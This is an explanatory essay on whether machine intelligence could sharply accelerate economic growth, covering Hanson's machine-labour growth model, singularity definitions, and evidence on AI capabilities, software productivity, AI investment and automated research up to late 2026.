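That return would have to apply to the worst project that anyone still thinks worth doing. A few spectacular investments aren't enough, because nobody owns the right to most future projects. Competitors rush to start each one as soon as it promises the ordinary market return, and the race uses up any extra profit. Only a technology that improves almost every kind of investment can raise the return on the worst project. Hanson thought that no technology so far had done this and that a single new one was unlikely to do it quickly.

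Hanson did think that all new technologies together might eventually bring fast growth. He inferred from growth rates at several dates that the relevant measure of saving had risen from 13 per cent in 1750 to 68 per cent in 1995. If that trend continued, the measure would approach 100 per cent around 2150, a level at which the model allows very fast growth. The date is weakly supported, because the saving figures come from the model rather than from records, and Hanson called the growth estimate for 1750 very crude.

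### Machines as workers

Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson described a technology that might meet this condition. He said radical nanotechnology would not, because although it would greatly reduce the cost of capital for manufacturing, manufacturing was less than 10 per cent of American GDP. Almost every investment, however, needs labour. In rich countries, about two thirds of income goes directly to wages, and Hanson regarded much of the rest as indirect payment for labour, such as the profits that entrepreneurs earn from earlier work.

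His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Human labour is the most valuable input in the economy.
2. Machines will become able to do most important mental tasks as well as people.
3. Manufacturers can make such machines much faster than families and schools can produce new workers.
4. The cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so the cost of machine workers will fall equally fast.
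5. Therefore the growth rate of total output will rise sharply.

The fourth step connects computing's speed to total output. It can do so because, by the second step, computers replace the largest input instead of being one cheap input among many.

Hanson pictured the tasks of the economy as a landscape. The tasks at which people have the greatest advantage over machines, such as gourmet cooking, lie on high ground, and machines do everything below sea level. Along the shore, people and machines are equally good value. As machines get better or cheaper, the water rises and machines take over more tasks.

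Automation has opposite effects on wages. Machines replace people in the newly automated tasks, but cheaper machine work also makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars, saddle makers and stable hands lost income, while machinists and car designers earned more because so much money now depended on their work. Hanson thought that the gains had mostly outweighed the losses up to 2008.

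He expected this to change if the water reached a wide plateau, where a small rise would flood a huge area. This could happen with emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of particular human brains. An emulation would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person, so once it became cheap enough for one job, it would soon be cheap enough for most.

Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then accelerate. Firms could build new workers as fast as they needed them, which he thought could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of those workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. And a faster-growing economy would use and develop more computers, so computing would probably improve faster. Only the third reason involves faster progress in chips, and his conclusion can hold without it. He also stressed that growth could accelerate even if the machines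 were no cleverer than people and arrived gradually.

### A model of growth with machine labour

The quantitative version came earlier. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, started from a standard equation for output:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ, with L = H + U

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, K is capital such as buildings and education, and M is ordinary computers. Labour L consists of human workers H and machines U that can take their place. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1 per cent.

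At first a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so U is zero. Computer prices fall steadily until machine workers are worth buying, and after that firms buy more of them whenever it pays. Hanson worked out the steady growth rate of output in each phase:

Before: g = (a + α·n + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

After: g = (a + (α + γ)·p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, n is population growth, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5, γ at 0.02, a at 1 per cent a year, n at 1.5 per cent, and p at about 35 per cent, which means that computer prices halve every two years. Before machine labour, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months.

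Between the two equations, the weight on falling computer prices rises from 0.02 to 0.27, which raises their contribution to the numerator from 0.7 to 9.4 points. The denominator also falls from 0.48 to 0.23, because extra output can now pay for extra workers, whereas the growth of the human population doesn't depend on output. This reinvestment is why output can double every 18 months even though computer prices still take two years to halve.

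The table applies the same equations to other rates of progress in computing.

| Time for computer prices to halve | Doubling time of output before machine labour | Doubling time of output after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 years | 10 months |
| 2 years (Hanson's assumption) | 16 years | 18 months |
| 4 years | 19 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 years | 22 years | 5.6 years |
| Prices never fall | 24 years | 16 years |

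In Hanson's model, making chips improve twice as fast, without machine labour, shortens the doubling time of output only from 16 years to 12. Adding machine labour shortens it to 18 months, even if chips improve no faster than before. An acceleration this large depends on computer prices continuing to fall. If prices stayed constant, machine labour would raise growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 per cent a year. The slowdown in computing since the mid-2010s therefore weakens Hanson's forecast but does not eliminate the predicted acceleration.

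The results also depend heavily on the exponents. Hanson reported that, with the initial growth rate kept the same, raising them by a fifth cuts the later doubling time to less than six months, while lowering them by a fifth gives about 2.9 years. If machines could do only half of all labour, as measured by labour's exponent, output would double about every four years.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. The economy in this version doubles every 16 years when labour's exponent is 0.25, and every 13 months when machines have taken over enough work to lower the exponent to 0.241. At 0.24, growth accelerates without limit. Growth in an economy so close to this threshold should have responded strongly to small increases in the role of computers, but American growth in the 1990s did not. Hanson preferred the version with fixed rates of progress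 because it was more conservative.

In another version, machines take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage, but the change can still be quick. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over machines, and that advantage is three times as great three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years.

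Even as the economy grows, human wages in the model eventually fall about as fast as computer prices once machines can do most jobs, unless people keep a large advantage in some work or customers want human service for its own sake. People who own a constant share of the capital would still get richer.

### Where the link could fail

Wages pay for physical as well as mental work. Machines that could reason but not lay bricks or care for patients would replace only part of the labour in Hanson's equation. He assumed that engineers would solve this with robot bodies, but the prices of those bodies might not fall as fast as the prices of chips.

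A more general weakness is that the model combines inputs with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Hanson calculated that if some jobs could be done only by people, with an exponent of 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18. These jobs slow growth only a little because their share of income stays constant. With an elasticity below 1, they would become bottlenecks, and growth would eventually fall back towards the rate at which people improved at them. Hanson's conclusion is secure if machines can do everything, but it weakens quickly if they can't do some essential tasks that other tasks can't easily replace.

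His estimate of the timing has not held up. He cited a projection from his work on growth modes, with wide uncertainty, that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. World product still takes more than twenty years to double. This counts against the extrapolation that produced the date, but it does not test the model, which covers only what happens after machines can replace most workers.

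### Smooth curves and sudden shifts

People also make the opposite mistake of treating Hanson's history as support for Kurzweil's curve. In the Econlib discussion, a reader, Dave Milovich, pointed out that Kling had cited Hanson's paper alongside Kurzweil's forecast, although Kurzweil's growth rate keeps rising and Hanson's stays steady within each mode. Milovich suggested fitting a double exponential to Hanson's data and guessed from the graphs that it would contribute almost nothing.

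A rough calculation supports his guess. By Hanson's estimate, world output was doubling about every 909 years in AD 1 and about every 15 years in 2000. On a smooth double exponential through both figures, the growth rate doubles every 338 years. The doubling time in 4000 BC would then be more than three million years, and output would have grown by less than half between then and AD 1, whereas it grew about twentyfold over that period in Hanson's farming mode. The curve gives a doubling time of about 12 years in 2100, far too long to fit either Kurzweil's forecast or a new growth mode.

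If a theory predicts that the growth rate doubles every decade, twenty years without acceleration are strong evidence against it. Hanson's account predicts roughly constant growth rates until a new mode begins, so the same twenty years are little evidence for or against it. Sandberg remarked that steady growth within each mode contradicts the claim that innovation and growth have been speeding up recently. Anyone who cites Hanson's modes in support of Kurzweil therefore has to give up Kurzweil's claim that the statistics show a recent acceleration.

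A long record of falling computer prices does not show that a new growth mode is close. Hanson noted that 2025 was both his projected date for a new mode and roughly the date when cheap computers would match the brain's hardware, but he called this a coincidence. The first date came from the lengths of past eras and the second from chip prices, so neither confirms the other.

### Independent claims about a singularity

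The word "singularity" helps to hide these differences. Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature:

- accelerating change;
- technology that helps to improve itself;
- an intelligence explosion, in which clever machines design cleverer ones;
- the emergence of superintelligence;
- a horizon beyond which nobody can predict;
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation;
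- a crisis caused by growing complexity;
- the midpoint of one large S-curve, after which change slows;
- infinite progress in a finite time.

Sandberg classified Kurzweil's law under accelerating change and self-improving technology, and Hanson's growth modes under accelerating change, phase transition and the midpoint of an S-curve. The label they share, accelerating change, is broad enough to cause confusion. Sandberg defined it as exponential or faster growth in technology and added in brackets that economic growth and social change are linked to that growth, a step that Kurzweil's argument leaves out.

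Sandberg also reported a simpler grouping into accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, discussed these in 2007 as three schools of thought and argued that their bold claims tend to conflict, though their moderate claims are compatible. For example, if people can use smooth curves to date inventions decades ahead, the future is more predictable than the prediction horizon school holds. None of the three schools is in itself a claim about world product.

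The table shows which claims each economic argument needs.

| Claim | Kurzweil, 2001 | Hutter's suggestion | Hanson's machine labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing improves at an ever faster rate | Yes | No, a steady rate is enough | No, a steady rate is enough |
| Computers take over most human work | No | No, if buyers spend enough on computing | Yes |
| Machines become cleverer than people | No | No | No |
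| World output grows in distinct modes | No | No, though Hutter cites them as a precedent | No |
| The missing or crucial link | Progress speeds up in all industries | Computing takes most spending | Few essential tasks remain for people alone |

Even Hanson's two arguments are independent of each other. In his model of machine labour, growth becomes about ten times as fast, with output doubling every 18 months. His forecast that output will double in weeks is based on the size of earlier jumps between growth modes, and the standard version of the model does not produce it. Evidence that growth has accelerated smoothly since the Stone Age would therefore undermine the second forecast but not the first.

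## Artificial intelligence up to late 2026

Several companies now sell software that writes a working program from a sentence of instructions, which no one could buy when Kurzweil, Hutter and Hanson made these arguments. AI can also do part of a researcher's work, and businesses spend enough on it to affect the national accounts. Some steps in the three arguments can therefore now be checked against data.

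### Pre-training, reasoning and agents

Since about 2019, AI developers have added one method after another to the same basic program, the language model. They began with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Predictions improved as developers used bigger models, more text and more computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that the prediction error was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computation therefore cut the error by about 11 per cent. Each further cut of that size required another tenfold increase, so steady progress by this method required exponentially rising spending.

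In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem in writing before answering. During training, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens the patterns of reasoning that led to correct ones. This method works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or code editor and choosing each step based on the result of the last. One agent can direct others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a demonstration by Anthropic in which its Fable 5.2 model directed over 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop.

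These methods are only loosely paradigms in Kurzweil's sense, because each multiplies the value of the earlier ones instead of replacing them. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but a reasoning model starts out as a pre-trained model, and most agents are reasoning models with tools.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models without reasoning.

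Epoch fitted the faster trend to models released up to June 2026. If extended, it reaches 165.3 on 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, while the older trend reaches only about 145. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166.

This index can show a change of pace, but a straight line on it doesn't mean that ability grows by equal amounts, because the points have no natural unit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to early results and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the results best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test could not establish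 a precise growth rate.

All three of those measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Progress on the fourth did not speed up. On that measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

Reasoning raised the pace, at least in fields where a program can check the answers. Agents have so far not caused a second rise in the index. In the terms used for computing, the record looks more like a single jump between two steady rates than a double exponential.

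The cost of using AI has fallen too, which is closer to what Kurzweil measured. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own results, the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. No chip improves that quickly, so most of such a gain must come from software or pricing. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it is a single test chosen by the company selling the model.

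### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR originally found that this horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, after adding more long tasks to its test, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

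Part of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6, or 1.3 to 1.9 extra doublings, although neither model had changed. METR notes that the new doubling time is still within the margin of error of the old one.

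METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in May 2026, so measurements of the newest models can't show whether the growth rate of time horizons has changed.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a long horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. The human times come from skilled people new to the project, whereas an experienced employee already knows the code and the customers. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

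### A test of stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues fitted S-curves to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. With a single S-curve, the midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so progress should already have been slowing when they wrote in February 2026. They also multiplied two S-curves together, one for basic ability with a midpoint in November 2024 and one for reasoning with a midpoint in June 2026.

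The single S-curve fitted the data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But the comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because it was fitted by minimising errors in hours, which gives most weight to the longest horizons, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and his co-authors acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the same data they fitted it to.

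Later measurements count strongly against the single curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. GPT-5, released two months after the midpoint, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the original data, so the curve should level off below about four and a half hours, or seven hours on METR's revised scale. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

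The two-curve version is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, just when the time horizons can no longer be measured reliably. The Epoch index was still on its usual trend in September, which is mild evidence against a plateau.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues, plausibly, that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. A developer that devotes 1 per cent of its computation to reinforcement learning can raise that amount tenfold with little effect on its other work, but one that already uses half must buy more chips to do the same. Ge and his co-authors leave others to judge whether a new breakthrough will prevent a plateau.

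### From code to finished software

AI can speed up the economy only if its gains reach finished products. Programming is a good field in which to check this because developers took up AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

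The table shows developers' activity after they had adopted all three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | What it counts | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text written | 17.3 |
| Commits | Saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects | Separate bodies of code worked on | 1.5 |
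| Releases | Numbered versions made available to users | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and his co-authors attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. The pattern fits a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next.

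Better tools have not obviously eased the bottleneck. Automatic completion alone raised commits by about 40 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in releases was a little over a quarter of the increase in commits. For all three tools together, it was almost exactly a quarter.

Even the extra releases may overstate the gain to users. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and his co-authors found more new apps, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. The study doesn't cover software that firms write for themselves. It is not an experiment, although the two groups showed no difference in trend before adoption. An earlier randomised trial, which they cite, found that AI made experienced developers 19 per cent slower.

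In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. A model can score highly and still fall short at a job if the job depends on whichever part is done worst.

### Spending on AI and gains from using it

Total output has not accelerated comparably. World product still takes more than 22 years to double, and even the fast American growth in the third quarter was within the range of ordinary variation in FAI's model.

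AI can raise GDP when firms build it and when they use it. A data centre counts as investment in the year a company builds it, even if it never proves useful. This investment adds to GDP growth only when spending increases, so a company that spends $100 billion every year contributes nothing to growth after the first year. Imports reduce the effect further. When an American firm buys $1 million of servers from Taiwan, the purchase adds $1 million to investment, but the same amount is subtracted as imports when calculating GDP.

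The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4 per cent of GDP. Without the investment boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have encouraged other spending, which he guessed might have replaced about half of the lost growth. His figure does not subtract the imports that went into the investment.

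Gains from using AI should appear in productivity, but the recent period of faster American productivity growth began in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. AI use is also still far from universal. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. A firm counts as a user even if it has changed very little. If firms that produce a quarter of all output got 5 per cent more from the same inputs over five years, national productivity growth would rise by about 0.25 percentage points a year. That increase would be valuable but hard to detect in the statistics.

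### If investment kept growing by 77 per cent a year

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but AI accounts for most of the increase. The International Monetary Fund puts world GDP at roughly $124 trillion. The table assumes that the four companies' capital spending keeps growing by 77 per cent a year and that world GDP grows by 5 per cent a year, including inflation.

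| Year | Spending by the four firms | World GDP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $124 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $137 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | $151 trillion | 4.7% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | $166 trillion | 13% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | $183 trillion | 38% |
| 2036 | $219 trillion | $202 trillion | 108% |

If the four firms' spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would exceed all investment, about a quarter of world output, by 2034. It would exceed the output of the whole world in just under ten years. Long before that, either growth in spending has to slow down or the world economy has to speed up. Hanson describes the same two possibilities for any fast-growing process. For spending to keep growing at that rate while remaining a constant share of output, world GDP would have to double every 1.2 years.

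The arithmetic doesn't show whether growth in AI spending will slow, but slowing is the usual outcome. British railway investment reached about 7 per cent of national income in 1847 and then fell sharply, but the railways still transformed transport. If growth in AI spending fell to 20 per cent a year, the four firms' spending would not reach a tenth of world output until about 2047.

A slowdown in spending would also slow AI's progress. If a dollar buys 40 per cent more computation each year and spending rises 77 per cent a year, the computation firms can buy grows about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 40 per cent if spending is flat. With flat spending, developers would depend much more on finding better methods, which AI could help them do.

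### How automated research could change the growth rate

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens when machines take over tasks in research as well as in production. A simplified version of their argument starts from

growth rate of A = c · R / A^β

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as technology advances. If people do all the research, growth settles at the growth rate of R divided by β. In chipmaking, effort grew by about 7 per cent a year and transistor density by 35 per cent, so β was about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors estimated a β of about 3, so ideas get harder to find much faster there.

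If machines do the research, better technology (A) increases research effort (R). When a 1 per cent improvement in A raises R by θ per cent, the growth rate is proportional to A^(θ − β). Growth speeds up if θ is greater than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and slows if θ is smaller. In AI software, θ could be about 1, because an algorithm twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. With θ at 1, each doubling of A would take 57 per cent as long as the one before if β were 0.2, but four times as long if β were 3.

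The same automated researchers could therefore cause explosive growth in one technology and very little in the whole economy. For the economy, θ might be well above 1, since better technology also raises output, which pays for more machines. Nobody has measured θ for the economy, because machines have never done most of the world's research.

### Research tasks left to people

The feedback is much weaker while people still have to do some of the work. Aghion and his co-authors treat research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the limit on the total gain from a fast sector also applies to research effort. Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for half of research spending. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total effort could rise at most fourfold, or a hundredfold if those tasks accounted for 90 per cent of spending. With the elasticity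 of 0.25 that Demirer and his co-authors found in software, the limits fall to about 2.5-fold and 22-fold.

A hundredfold increase would make the economy grow much faster for a time, but growth would then return to its earlier pace. With a β of 3, technology would eventually be 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

Growth can stay higher if automation continues. Suppose the tasks left to people, weighted by their original share of research spending, shrink by 5 per cent a year, and machines do all the others almost for free. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort grows by 10 per cent a year and technology by about 3.3 per cent. This growth would be steady, but far faster than recent American productivity growth. Aghion and his co-authors similarly found that automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year can produce constant growth.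 Growth would explode only if machines did practically all the tasks, so that people no longer limited research effort.

Jones and Tonetti built a model of this kind, in which firms automate both production and research, and fitted it to the history of American automation. In the model, growth speeds up slowly over the next 75 years. Output is 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration (less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year) and 19 per cent higher in 2060. In their account, past growth came largely from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines that improve quickly, but the remaining weak links limit total output.

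The result depends on AI resembling earlier automation. If a machine could learn any job, engineers would not have to automate tasks one at a time, and the historical rate would be a poor guide.

### The case for explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Tom Davidson, 2021) defined explosive growth as world growth of at least 30 per cent a year, which doubles output in about 2.6 years. Falling birth rates had broken the feedback loop in Kremer's theory of population, and Davidson argued that AI could restore it. If machines can do people's work, firms can again turn extra output into extra workers.

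In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) used returns to scale to argue that AI could cause explosive growth. Doubling all the workers and equipment in an economy should roughly double its output. But twice as many workers also produce more ideas, which everyone can use, so output should more than double. These extra returns have not led to ever-faster growth because human labour cannot double on demand. They examined nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and people's preference for human service, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

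In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) applied Hulten's theorem and reached a very different estimate, that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of about 0.66 per cent over ten years. He estimated that firms could profitably use AI in that time for tasks worth 4.6 per cent of the economy, at an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent, and multiplied the two figures.

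Acemoglu's method suits a technology that makes a limited set of tasks somewhat cheaper. But it relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds only for small changes, and Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of AI models that are now several generations old. The estimate also leaves out AI's effect on research, which the opposing case depends on. Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that machines can replace people in nearly everything, which the evidence from software does not yet support. Most of the disagreement is about whether, and how soon, AI will be able to do this.

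### Feedback from AI to AI research

Automated research could have its first large effect in AI research itself, since developers can use each model to help build the next. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists modelled this loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They judged that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's contribution to its own development keeps speeding up its progress.

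Two of the economists summarised the paper in a note for METR (2026). They said the most uncertain quantity was how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which corresponds to θ in the simplified equation. Their numerical estimates were a rough first draft. An acceleration might fade because researchers ran short of data, chips or experiments, or because AI became good at research on algorithms without improving at other things. They did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

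Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), studied how fast such a loop could run. He emphasised the generation time, which is the time from one improvement to the next. AI capability can become infinite at a finite date, as some of the simple equations imply, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a model takes at least a month, for example, there can be no more than twelve generations in a year.

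Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed. With monthly generations, if the first doubled a model's ability, the second multiplied it by four, the third by eight and so on, ability would increase about 3 × 10²³-fold in a year. Ord's result rules out a mathematical singularity in this case, but an economy could change radically without one.

### Nordhaus's tests

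In the version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* published in 2021, Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear in American data well before growth exploded. His reasoning was that if computers and other capital can readily replace labour, capital should pile up and take a growing share of income, while productivity and wages both rise faster. (Wages rise in his model because each remaining worker has ever more capital to work with.)

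| Sign of a coming acceleration | Nordhaus's finding | Later American evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology takes a fast-growing share of spending | No, the rise was too slow | Computers' share of business income was about 3% in Jones and Tonetti's latest figures, below its peak |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% but below the rate of 1995–2004 |
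| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, slowly | Labour's share was about 54% in late 2025, compared with an average of 62% in 1947–2000 |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | The investment boom makes a further rise likely |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | – |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | No | The fall in computing costs has slowed since the mid-2010s |
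| Wage growth speeds up | No | Pay has grown more slowly than productivity, as labour's falling share implies |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Some signs pointed towards one, but they were changing so slowly that he projected the acceleration to be a century or more away.

Productivity growth has improved since then, and labour's share in late 2025 was the lowest in Bureau of Labor Statistics records, which began in 1947. AI is not the only possible cause of either change. Labour's share had been falling for two decades before language models became useful, and economists have also blamed globalisation, the growing power of large firms and the decline of trade unions.

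The investment boom has made some of these tests less informative. If firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, information technology will make up a larger share of capital even if the chips turn out to be a poor investment. Productivity growth is harder to raise by spending alone. An increase in it that lasted after AI investment levelled off, and reached industries that don't make computers or software, would be much better evidence that AI was changing the growth rate.
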